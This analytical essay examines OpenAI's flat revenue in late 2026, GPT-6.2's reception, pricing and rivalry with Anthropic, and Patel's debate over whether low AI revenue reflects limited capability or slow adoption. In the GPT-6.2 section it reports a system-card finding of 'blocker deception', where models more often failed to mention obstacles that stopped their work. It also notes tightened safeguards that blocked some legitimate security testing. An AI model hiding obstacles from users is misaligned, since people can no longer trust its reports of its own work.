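Moving from Plus to Pro costs another $180 a month, so for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, the upgrade pays for itself if it saves three hours a month. People who renew for months have presumably found work that the models do well enough to save them that much time. When they also use the plan far more than OpenAI expected, capability is unlikely to limit sales to them. Retention figures for Pro would strengthen this inference. Earnest Analytics found that ChatGPT kept its paying customers longer than other AI tools did, but it did not report Pro separately.

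The other 99% of subscribers give a forecaster less evidence than their number suggests, because they only turned down more of something they already had. Someone who asks ChatGPT ten questions a day and never reaches the limit on Plus has no reason to buy 20 times the allowance, however good the models are. If someone tried ChatGPT agent and stopped using it, that is much better evidence of a shortcoming.

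The small number of high payers is some evidence that the models' usefulness was limited. If AI could do most of an office worker's job, it could easily save another three hours a month, and workers or their employers would be buying far more of it. Anthropic's average of less than $75 a month for users who don't write code suggests the same, because it comes from businesses that could have paid for more. Falling prices may partly explain that figure, since a firm can get more work done for $75 than it could a year earlier. But heavy spending was concentrated among a minority of users, many of them programmers, and a forecast about most economically valuable work depends on what AI can do for everyone else.

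## Testing the product and its rivals: GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. It beat its predecessor on most tests and cost 20% less per token, so neither a high price nor a lack of progress would obviously explain weak sales. At the end of that month, the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal forecast.

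The Wall Street Journal reported these figures on 3 December, citing unnamed sources who blamed the new model. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) wrote that sales had stalled largely because of the model's disappointing debut, while Forlini wrote that its poor reception was "at least partially to blame". Both were summarizing the Journal's story, so they aren't independent evidence.

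### Why GPT-6.2 cannot explain October

October and November have 61 days, and GPT-6.2 was on sale for fewer than 14 of them. If $50 billion was 20% below the forecast, OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion. Growing from $50 billion to $62.5 billion in two months takes about 12% a month, a slower pace than OpenAI had managed in the third quarter. The table shows how the gap would have opened if the forecast rose steadily and actual revenue stayed flat throughout:

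| Date | Forecast | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | $50 billion | $50 billion | none |
| 31 October | $55.9 billion | $50 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 17 November | $59.5 billion | $50 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 30 November | $62.5 billion | $50 billion | $12.5 billion |

On these assumptions, about three quarters of the shortfall existed before anyone could buy GPT-6.2.

The assumptions could be wrong, because only the first and last actual figures are public. OpenAI may have expected little growth in October and a big jump when the new model arrived. But if OpenAI annualizes a calendar month, GPT-6.2 would have needed to raise daily revenue by more than 50% from launch day to bring November up to the forecast. If it annualizes only the last few days of the month, a 25% rise would have been enough, though that is still a large increase for one model to produce in two weeks.

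Revenue could also have risen in October and then fallen after the launch, but customers would have had to cut their spending by billions of dollars a year within two weeks, though many of them pay monthly. The figures are also rounded, so an increase from $48 billion to $51 billion would fit the words "almost" and "roughly" in the two reports. Few people would call that a stall if the forecast hadn't been so high.

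A new model can affect sales before its release if customers wait for it. According to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6.2“拉”了，一个神鬼二象性的模型* (2026), a Chinese review, OpenAI had been testing GPT-6.2 with a limited group for half a month. Rumours from those testers might explain some hesitation in early November, but hardly any in early October.

The stall was also broader than one would expect from a single disliked model. According to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), both consumers and businesses raised their spending less than OpenAI had expected over the two months. At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 to subscribers in ChatGPT Work and Codex, so people who used only the ordinary chat window had little opportunity to try it and dislike it.

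OpenAI's response to the story doesn't help much with the timing. The company told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, which ended before the flat months began. It also said that advertising was growing rapidly, and Park reported that ChatGPT's advertising had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue. If the total was flat while advertising grew, revenue from everything else must have shrunk a little. For example, if advertising had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion since September, the rest would have fallen from $48 billion to $47 billion.

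### What improved and what did not

The best independent scores come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its Intelligence Index combines tests of reasoning, knowledge and professional work, and its Coding Agent Index measures how well a model writes and explains software when working as an agent. The other results in this table come from OpenAI or, in the last row, from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers:

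| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 62, up from 57 |
| Coding Agent Index | 53, unchanged |
| Multistep professional work (Agents' Last Exam) | up 5.2 points |
| Consulting, finance and design tasks (GDPval v2) | up 6.2 points |
| Scientific research workflows (Terminal-Bench-Science) | up 9 points |
| Legal tasks (Legal Agent Benchmark) | more than three times as many completed |

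The scores on the two indices appear in 虎嗅网's review. The other results come from that review and from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

The independent index rose too, so the gains were real, but they were uneven. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper version, scored three points lower on coding than GPT-6.1 Sol. Most of the drop came from a test of answering questions about code, in which the new model left out key facts more often. Human judges rated GPT-6.2 Astra the best at building interactive 3D scenes, and it led an early test of planning for robots, but few businesses were paying for either GPT-6.2 model.

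The new model may also be more likely than the older one to guess when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. It did so 59% of the time at its highest effort setting. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported 51% for the older model, although the test may have changed in between.

Programmers are among the heaviest buyers of AI, so an unchanged coding score matters more to revenue than a record in 3D design. A coding team that already used GPT-6 Astra had little reason to spend more after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. If it had been happy with the same score in September, it had no obvious reason to spend less either. The flat score can therefore explain why spending did not rise, but it can explain a fall only if a rival had improved in the meantime.

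### What early testers disliked

The most widely shared criticism came from a developer who posts as Theo. Forlini reported that he "genuinely hated" parts of the model and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding, but praised its computer use as "nuts". According to 虎嗅网, he asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. After about two hours it stopped and prompted him to identify the file where one of its own internal processes had saved a video. He also found its explanations long and hard to understand, and couldn't tell whether a long job had finished or produced anything.

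Other early testers had similar trouble. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes models that got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped working on assignments too early and wrote confusing summaries. In one case, days of attempted improvements left a coding project working worse than before. Testers also found that GPT-6.2 Astra detected problems other models had missed and produced unusual solutions.

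Good scores and bad reviews can both be accurate. A benchmark usually gives the model complete instructions and checks only the final result, so a confusing explanation doesn't lower the score. But a person using the model has to read that explanation. In the earlier example of a computer-use agent, a user who spent $2 checking each result needed the agent to succeed 73% of the time. If unclear summaries raise the cost of checking to $5, the agent has to succeed 83% of the time, so a model can become more capable and still be less worth using.

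OpenAI's own testing gives some support to one of the complaints. The section on "blocker deception" in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had stopped their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the problem.

Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them, according to Keverenge. He accepted that the models still needed better creative taste and needed to be easier to use. His explanation is plausible for reviews that testers had written in advance. If it is right, reviews of the finished version should have been clearly better than those of the early one. The day after launch, 虎嗅网 found GPT-6.2's slides, web browsing and computer use good,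 but relayed the same complaints from developers about long coding tasks. Its reviewer compared the model to a car with a manual gearbox because it did only as much as the user spelled out. The review is weak evidence against Sottiaux's explanation, since some of those developers may also have used the early version.

This evidence shows that some experienced users were unhappy, but not how many customers agreed with them or spent less as a result. Reviewers with early access are mostly programmers with strong opinions, and a lawyer whose assistant now completes three times as many tasks may never have read their reviews.

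OpenAI also tightened the model's safeguards on cybersecurity work and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate security testing, Newsroom America reports. This gave some customers a reason to avoid the model that was unrelated to its quality. The company has not said how much business this affected.

### A more expensive model that sold

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is a useful comparison because it came from the same company 11 weeks earlier. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling it a "generational leap". The announcement drew 36 million views in about nine hours, according to Latent Space. But the launch blog post was late and broken, and paying subscribers had to wait for access while well-known reviewers already had it. OpenAI gave subscribers a free reset of their usage limits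 for each day they waited.

Anyone who had looked only at the general index and the price would have expected GPT-6 Astra to do worse than GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Change from the previous model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | 2.5 times as high | 20% lower |
| Intelligence Index | no change | up 5 points |
| Coding Agent Index | up 2 points | no change |

The first column compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the second compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis used an older version of its index in September, so only the changes in score can be compared across columns.

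The general index left out much of what was new about GPT-6 Astra, including improvements that users notice on the first day. OpenAI reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding, it used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest effort setting, which roughly offset its higher price.

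GPT-6 Astra did not lead in coding either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 164 on Epoch AI's measure of software engineering, behind 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Demand was still strong in September, so being second to Anthropic in coding is unlikely on its own to explain weak demand in November.

Demand after GPT-6 Astra's September launch was so strong that OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan to new subscribers within about a week. But Astra was on sale for less than four of the quarter's 13 weeks, so it shouldn't get credit for all of the quarter's growth. For the same reason, GPT-6.2 shouldn't get all the blame for the next two months. Use of OpenAI's agents had already begun to rise sharply in July, with GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work.

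The September surge may have contributed to the flat months that followed. Customers spend heavily on trying an exciting new model, which inflates that month's annualized revenue. If some of September's spending was experimental, OpenAI could have gained regular customers in October but lost as much revenue from experimenters who left.

The pause in $200 subscriptions is a less promising explanation. OpenAI had forecast at most 1.2 million Pro subscribers for 2026, who would bring in about $2.9 billion a year if they all paid $200 a month. Even if the pause had cost OpenAI a fifth of that, the loss would be $0.6 billion, a tenth of the gap that had opened by the end of October. A wider shortage of chips could have cost much more by slowing the service for businesses, but OpenAI was loosening its usage limits by November, which a company short of chips would be unlikely to do.

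### How a better model can lower revenue

Of the possible explanations, a high price is the easiest to reject. According to Willison, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million new input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic had also cut its price by 20%. Buyers had no reason to prefer Anthropic's best model on price per token, and on some tests OpenAI's model was far cheaper per task. OpenAI reported that it scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost, although Fable's result left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model.

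A low price is harder to dismiss. Agents resend the same text many times, so much of their input is cached, and OpenAI cut the price of cached input by 60%. Suppose a long coding session uses 500,000 new input tokens, 10 million cached ones and 100,000 output tokens:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $5 | $4 |
| Cached input | $10 | $4 |
| Output | $5 | $4 |
| Total | $20 | $12 |

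The bill falls by 40% even if the new model uses as many tokens as the old one. On two of the tests in OpenAI's announcement, GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than a third as much per task as GPT-6 Astra. A firm that spent $30,000 a month on 10,000 such tasks would now spend less than $10,000, and OpenAI would lose revenue unless the firm more than tripled its workload. However, Willison's pelican drawings cost 40% more than with the older model at the maximum setting, though they cost 37% less at "high".

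This effect, too, was limited to two weeks in November, but OpenAI had been selling cheaper alternatives for longer. It released GPT-6.1 Sol and later GPT-6.1 Terra between the two Astra models. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 and $10 per million tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price, and scored 55 on the Intelligence Index against GPT-6 Astra's 57. A customer that moved half of its tokens from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol would cut its bill by 40% while using OpenAI's models as much as before.

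Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the index at about 15% of the cost per task. The more efficient model also let subscribers do more within the same allowance, which OpenAI advertised as a feature, but this gave them less reason to buy credits or a bigger plan. 虎嗅网 adds that OpenAI's repeated resets of usage limits were popular, though free usage brings in no money either.

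Cheaper models can therefore explain flat revenue in October even if customers were satisfied. If this explanation is right, the number of tasks customers gave to OpenAI's models kept growing while the average price fell. But Anthropic was also cutting prices and its revenue was rising fast, which counts against this explanation.

### What rivals earned in the same weeks

*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $71 billion on 30 September to $81 billion on 31 October, or 14% in a month. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 also reports the $10 billion rise in *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). GPT-6.2 cannot account for that month's change.

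Anthropic multiplies its usage fees over the latest 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, so one strong month can inflate the total. It warned investors that growth would slow, perhaps sharply. But a single unusual month is unlikely to account for all of October's growth, which followed a quarter in which reported revenue grew from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year had also risen from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year.

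How much of that money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI is unknown. Consider two companies, A and B, that earn $50 million and $70 million a month. Everyone expects A to reach $60 million next month, but it stays at $50 million:

| What happens to the missing $10 million | A | B | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers spend it with A, as expected | $60 million | $70 million | $130 million |
| Buyers spend it with B instead | $50 million | $80 million | $130 million |
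| Buyers don't spend it | $50 million | $70 million | $120 million |

A's result is equally bad in the last two rows. In one, the industry grows by 8%, as it would have if A had met its target, and in the other it doesn't grow at all. Someone who saw only A's accounts couldn't tell which had happened.

The real figures for October resemble the middle row, so spending on frontier AI did not stall that month. If OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, the two companies' total rose from $121 billion to $131 billion, also 8%. The total is rough because Anthropic includes its cloud partners' share of sales and OpenAI mostly doesn't, but removing that share would barely change the growth rate.

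That still doesn't prove that customers switched. Anthropic's new revenue could have come from firms that had never considered OpenAI, or from existing customers who used Claude more. If customers did switch, the cause was probably an earlier release. Zhang and colleagues found that rivals usually take a model's revenue share over months, so Claude Fable 5.1, which was on sale by the start of September, is a more likely cause than any November release. 박 reports that OpenAI spent most of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and productivity tools.

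Google's part is harder to establish. Forlini reported that its Neon model was gaining share on OpenRouter, but Neon came out in late November, too late to affect more than the last days of the period. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the third quarter, but that figure is weak evidence about October and includes computing power that Google sells to Anthropic. Forlini also mentions Ergo, an open model from Amazon, but Amazon didn't launch it until December.

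### Which explanations remain

GPT-6.2's reception may have cost OpenAI some sales in the second half of November, but it doesn't explain most of the shortfall well because the timing is wrong. Competition from Anthropic fits October best, since it accounts for both Anthropic's growth and OpenAI's stall. The move to cheaper OpenAI models and the end of September's experimental spending could each have added to the stall, even if no customers left. Limited capability is unlikely to be the main cause, because OpenAI's models were at least as good in November as when its sales were rising fast, and a rival with somewhat better models was still growing quickly.

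The unnamed sources may know things that outsiders don't, such as which customers cancelled and why. They may also have found a disappointing model easier to blame than a forecast that had been too high. A few figures would show whether they were right:

| Figure | GPT-6.2 was to blame if | Something else was to blame if |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue on 31 October | it was well above $50 billion | it was already flat |
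| Tasks completed with OpenAI's models | they fell after 17 November | they kept rising while revenue per task fell |
| Spending by customers who tried GPT-6.2 | it fell more than that of similar customers who didn't | both groups changed alike |
| Anthropic's growth | it sped up after 17 November | it was as fast in October |

The October figure would be the most useful, and OpenAI already has it. Models sold to developers are usually judged in their second and third months, which for GPT-6.2 run from mid-December 2026 to mid-February 2027. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and if its filing is as detailed as Anthropic's, the filing should at least show quarterly revenue on a standard accounting basis.

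## Telling limited capability from slow integration

OpenAI's flat autumn involved one company over two months. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applied the argument from low revenue to the whole industry. He concluded that models could not yet do the work they were supposed to do, because AI companies earned very little compared with the people who did that work. He dismissed the usual alternative explanation, that new technology takes a long time to spread, as "cope" (a comforting excuse).

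Patel expected human-level AI within a decade or two and thought most people underestimated how much it would change the world. But he disagreed with those who believed it had nearly arrived and blamed the missing revenue on customers' slow adoption.

### Patel's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Knowledge workers, who work mainly by thinking and writing, earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.
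2. AI as capable as those workers would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read a firm's messages and files within minutes, and its copies could share what they learned. The firm would also avoid the risk of a bad hire, because every copy would be the same as one it had already vetted.
3. Firms hire people all the time, despite the trouble and the risk.
4. So firms would soon spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that was as capable as their staff.
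5. They spend far less than that, so current models are not that capable.

For the second step, Patel quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes says that anyone who thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take a long time to enter the economy should ask how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" manage to do it immediately, since AGI could do whatever they do. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he defines AGI as a system that can do by itself what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company, and he says that no such system exists yet. His comparison is a prediction about future AI, but Patel uses it to infer that today's models must fall short, since AI has not entered the economy in this way.

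Most people in the dispute would agree that the models are not equal to human knowledge workers. Patel put the argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said he didn't believe that AI was basically at AGI, and that everyone in the room would know if it were. They disagreed about how much of the missing revenue came from the models' limits and how much from customers' delays. Patel wrote in his essay that the models are "nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers", which is a much stronger claim than saying they are not equal.

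### The size of the gap

Patel wrote that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, but a factor of 10,000 seems too high. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $30 billion. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, the gap is a factor of 1,000. In the interview, Patel put the wages of all workers at more than $50 trillion, which would make the factor about 1,700. For it to reach 10,000, wages would have to be $300 trillion, more than twice the output of the world economy. Patel may have had a single company in mind, since Anthropic's revenue of $9–10 billion was roughly 5,000 times smaller than $50 trillion.

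The factor of 1,000 is based on wages, which are the wrong measure of what AI would earn. If several companies sold AI that could do an accountant's job, competition would push the price towards the cost of the computing power. If that price were 5% of the wage, AI that did all $30 trillion of knowledge work would bring in $1.5 trillion a year, or 50 times what the two companies were earning. The 5% is made up, and a shortage of chips could keep the price much higher for years. But a forecaster who accepts Patel's first step has to assume some percentage, and that assumption can change the gap by more than a factor of ten.

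The gap also shrank to less than a quarter of its earlier size in the ten months to the end of October 2026. By then the two companies' combined annualized revenue was around $131 billion, if OpenAI's stayed flat in October, and $30 trillion is about 230 times that.

### Hiring a person and installing a system

The second step is weaker than it looks, because employers have had a very long time to adapt to employing people. They have contracts, payrolls, insurance and a body of law that settles who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. No such arrangements are in place for an AI system, however quickly it can read the files. Even with these arrangements, some skilled immigrants face delays. A foreign doctor, for example, may need years to requalify.

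This objection applies less to an AI that is "entrepreneurial", to use Byrnes's word, because an AI that could run a company would not need a large firm to hire it. Its owner could set it up as, say, a translation agency and take customers from agencies whose lawyers were still reviewing the contract to use it. Licensing requirements would slow this down in some industries, but many don't have them.

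Amodei's reply to Patel concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which already worked and was easy to set up. He said start-ups and keen individuals adopted such tools "many months" sooner than large companies, though he saw no good reason for developers at large companies to adopt Claude Code later. At a large firm, the legal department has to approve the purchase and the tool has to pass security checks. Senior managers have to decide it is worth, for example, $50 million, and then explain to people two levels below them how 3,000 developers will start using it.

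Amodei sells the product, so he has an incentive to blame missing sales on his customers' procedures, and he gave no figures. The comparison is still a good one, because the tool and the kind of work are nearly the same on both sides. However, large firms tend to have older and more tangled software, so the agent may actually be less useful to them.

Dario Amodei's spending plans are better evidence that he believes what he says. He had a hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, but he thought the trillions in revenue might take another year or two to follow, or five at most. Anthropic was therefore ordering less computing power than its growth rate alone would justify. He said that if it bought $1 trillion worth a year for 2027 and its revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The same caution would make sense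 for someone who was privately unsure about the technology.

The third step, that firms hire constantly, supports Patel's case more strongly. If employers fill a tenth of their knowledge jobs each year and give AI one in ten of those openings, AI would take over 1% of the work in a year. At full wages, that work is worth $300 billion, ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning. At 5% of wages, it is worth only $15 billion, but with a discount that large, firms would very likely give AI more than one opening in ten.

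### Adoption over decades

Amodei expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to spread at closer to the usual pace. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they argue that its transformative effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a technology from two later stages, innovation and diffusion. In the law journal Jotwell's summary, innovation turns the invention into a useful tool, and diffusion is the broader social process through which people come to use that tool widely. Narayanan illustrates the sequence with language models in slides based on the paper. The models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built from them. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Later, people adapt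 what they do to the technology, for instance by having software made for themselves alone.

Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and says that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. ChatGPT's launch had already made this gap clear, and coding agents are a later example. It took a lot of engineering to build a tool that let models open files, run programs and read the error messages, and other professions may not have an equivalent yet.

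Patel answers that people had to work out how to use earlier technologies, whereas an AI worker could work it out for itself. This is convincing for AI that really is like a worker, but these releases were tools. Companies had to work out where to use GPT-4.5, and users had to think of jobs for ChatGPT agent. For products like these, Narayanan and Kapoor's stages are the better guide, and some delay between a good model and widespread use is normal.

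### When integration work replaces a missing skill

Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist thought AI had a long way to go, and gave the example of looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses that people are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training system for every small part of their job, in every laboratory that prepares its slides differently.

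A new technician could learn to sort dots in an afternoon. If a technician spends 50 hours a year on the job at $40 an hour, a $20,000 custom classifier would take ten years to pay for itself, even if it never made a mistake.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* reports that economists found 80% of tasks in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, were technically possible to automate. But once they included the cost of customizing a system for each business, only 23% of the tasks, measured by what workers earned for them, were both possible and worth automating.

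Anyone who believes in slow integration can cite that result, since the technology worked but the $20,000 customization was too expensive. Patel can cite it too, because a system that learned like a person would not have needed the customization. In cases like this, it is unclear whether capability or integration is to blame until someone finds out what would bring the cost down. If the next model can sort the dots after seeing five examples and a sentence of explanation, the problem was limited capability. If the model stays the same and the cost falls because a supplier has already built the classifier for 500 other laboratories, the problem was slow integration.

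This also limits what Patel can infer from revenue. A model that can do 90% of a job may bring in almost no revenue if the remaining 10% is spread throughout the day's work, so that a person has to be there anyway. Low revenue would then be compatible with models quite close to human ability as well as models far from it. Patel seems to accept something like this when he predicts that AI's impact could be explosive once it matches the best people.

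He has separate evidence that on-the-job learning is the missing skill. AI companies were paying teams of suppliers to build practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this money would be wasted if models were about to learn those skills at work. Amodei replied that the aim was for models to generalize from the practice tasks, not to cover every skill. Models trained on a narrow set of texts had generalized badly until developers trained them on much broader ones, and he expected the same pattern with practice tasks. He also thought models could learn a good deal from what they read during a task, since a million tokens can hold days' worth of a person's learning. Testing the models on unfamiliar software would settle that point without sales figures.

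### How long a delay would have to be

In a fast-growing market, even a short delay can hide a lot of revenue. Amodei said that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. Assume that the revenue AI could earn if everyone adopted it instantly also grows tenfold a year, and that customers are *L* years behind. Then:

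potential revenue ÷ actual revenue = 10^*L*

| Delay | Potential revenue as a multiple of actual revenue |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 5.6 |
| 1 year | 10 |
| 20 months | about 46 |
| 3 years | 1,000 |

If "many months" means nine, delay explains a factor of 5.6, which would leave most of a 1,000-fold gap to be explained by missing capability. But if AI labour would sell at 5% of wages, the gap is only 50-fold, and a delay of about 20 months could explain nearly all of it. If the delay were decades, we could infer almost nothing from revenue about what current models can do.

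The formula assumes the same delay for every customer and attributes all growth in potential revenue to better models, so the numbers are only illustrative. They do show why total revenue can't settle whether capability is limited or integration is slow, because the price of AI labour and the length of the delay are both unknown, and plausible values give opposite answers.

### Predictions that differ

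More detailed data could separate the two explanations, because they make different predictions about who uses a model and when:

| | If capability is missing | If integration is slow |
|---|---|---|
| After a better model arrives | Use jumps within weeks, then levels off | Use of the same model keeps climbing for months or years |
| Firms with the same model and similar work | Similar results | Large differences, which shrink as slow firms copy fast ones |
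| Early users | Many try it on real work and leave | Most of those who finish setting it up stay and find more uses |
| Work that needs little integration | Low use there too, except where models happen to be good | High use there, low use elsewhere |
| Cost of adapting a model to a new job | Falls when the model improves | Falls as suppliers and customers gain experience |

Evidence on the first row favours capability, at least for developers. Fradkin found that their use of new models on OpenRouter settles within weeks, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in a quarter once its coding agent had a good enough model. However, these customers face very little integration work, so the speed of their response can serve as a baseline for everyone else. If use per developer at banks regularly reaches the level of start-ups nine months after start-ups get there, slow integration is delaying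 uptake by nine months. Anthropic and OpenAI could check this in their records.

Retention is harder to interpret than the table suggests. ChatGPT agent lost three quarters of its weekly users within months, and the product required no integration work, so that can't have been why they left. But users who stay with a tool can be wrong about how much it helps them. In a 2025 study that Patel mentioned, experienced developers working on software projects they already knew felt more productive with AI, but measured by their output they were about 20% less productive. A firm may also keep a mediocre system because it has already paid to install it. Growth in use among firms that have finished installation is therefore a better sign of capability than renewal alone.

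The two explanations are hardest to tell apart in coding. Programmers need little integration and use AI heavily, as Codex's growth showed, which fits the view that slow integration limits uptake elsewhere. But Patel pointed out that a programmer's files contain much of what a new colleague would otherwise take months to learn, and Amodei agreed that a model can pick this up just by reading them. Coding may therefore be ahead because it's a rare job in which an AI doesn't have to learn at work, which fits the limited-capability explanation equally well.

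A better test would use work that needs little integration but a lot of learned judgment. Patel has spent years trying to build AI tools for simple jobs on his own podcast, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The input and output are text, he has no legal department to convince, and he wants the tools to work. He told Amodei that the models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and that he still hired people because he could not help a model improve over time the way he could help an employee. He is only one customer, and his taste in clips may be unusually hard to learn, but slow integration doesn't explain his choice well.

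Amodei attributed some of the delay to limited capability. He thought that models' unreliable use of computers was "actually blocking deployment", even though scores on the OSWorld benchmark had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. Models would have to use computers more reliably before they could do a job like video editing.

### Same models, different firms

A field experiment published in March 2026 tested whether firms with the same models get different results. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning studied 515 fast-growing start-ups around the world. All of them got frontier models, credits to pay for API use and technical training. The researchers also gave a randomly chosen group case studies of how other firms had reorganized their work around AI. The remaining firms attended workshops on general entrepreneurship, according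 to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

| Outcome | Firms that got the case studies, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of acquiring paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside investment | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | no change |

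Because the researchers assigned the case studies at random, the firms' technical skill and access to models can't explain these differences. Knowing where to use AI evidently mattered, even for small firms with no bureaucracy to slow them down. The researchers call finding those uses the "mapping problem". One field-services start-up replaced its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a series of AI modules, a use that most owners wouldn't think of when given a chatbot.

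The revenue result needs more caution than the count of uses. The largest gains went to the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm may have gained little. Many start-ups also have very small sales, so a few fast-growing firms can change the average a lot. One went from no revenue to $40,000, with four customers, during the ten-week programme. The case studies described business models as well as AI, so some of the benefit could have come from the business advice.

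The experiment supports slow integration as a cause of the gap that Patel described, but not as the main cause. The table shows the revenue of the start-ups, not of the companies that sold them AI, so the closest measure of demand for AI is the number of uses. If every customer of OpenAI and Anthropic had found 44% more uses at the start of 2026 and spent in proportion, the two companies' revenue would have been about $43 billion instead of $30 billion. Larger firms may have more to gain, and ten weeks is a short time, but the effect would have to be far bigger for revenue to reach trillions.

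Patel could also argue that the mapping problem supports his own view. A capable new employee soon notices where they could be useful and tells the boss. If researchers have to give the boss case studies before a model can be put to use, the model lacks an ability that people have.

Buteau, in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test*, summarizes a June 2026 working paper by Innessa Colaiacovo and Koning on 199 start-up founders. The paper suggests that adoption depends as much on founders' willingness to delegate as on what they believe AI can do. Some founders' reluctance to delegate would therefore slow adoption even if everyone agreed about what the models can do. But willingness partly depends on capability, since a founder who has had to redo an AI's work will be less willing to delegate to it again.

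Johnston and colleagues' comparison of Codex use in business and personal accounts supports the same conclusion, but it was not randomized. Together, the studies make it hard to dismiss slow integration as an excuse. But they do not contradict Patel's main inference for 2025, because nothing in them suggests that firms had AI as capable as their staff and failed to use it.

### Patel's change of mind

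Less than a year later, Patel (2026) had shortened his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now thought that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

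METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before, probably mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 worth of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

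Mathematics was the other large influence. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, a model could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Patel thinks AI research is even better suited to this kind of progress. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was proving theorems without asking deep new questions. Patel replied that AI companies need deep questions much less than mathematicians do. They need methods that train better models, and they can measure whether a method works.

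This reversed one part of the December essay, in which Patel thought it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. He compared the idea to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. By November he believed that AI could speed up research enormously without that ability.

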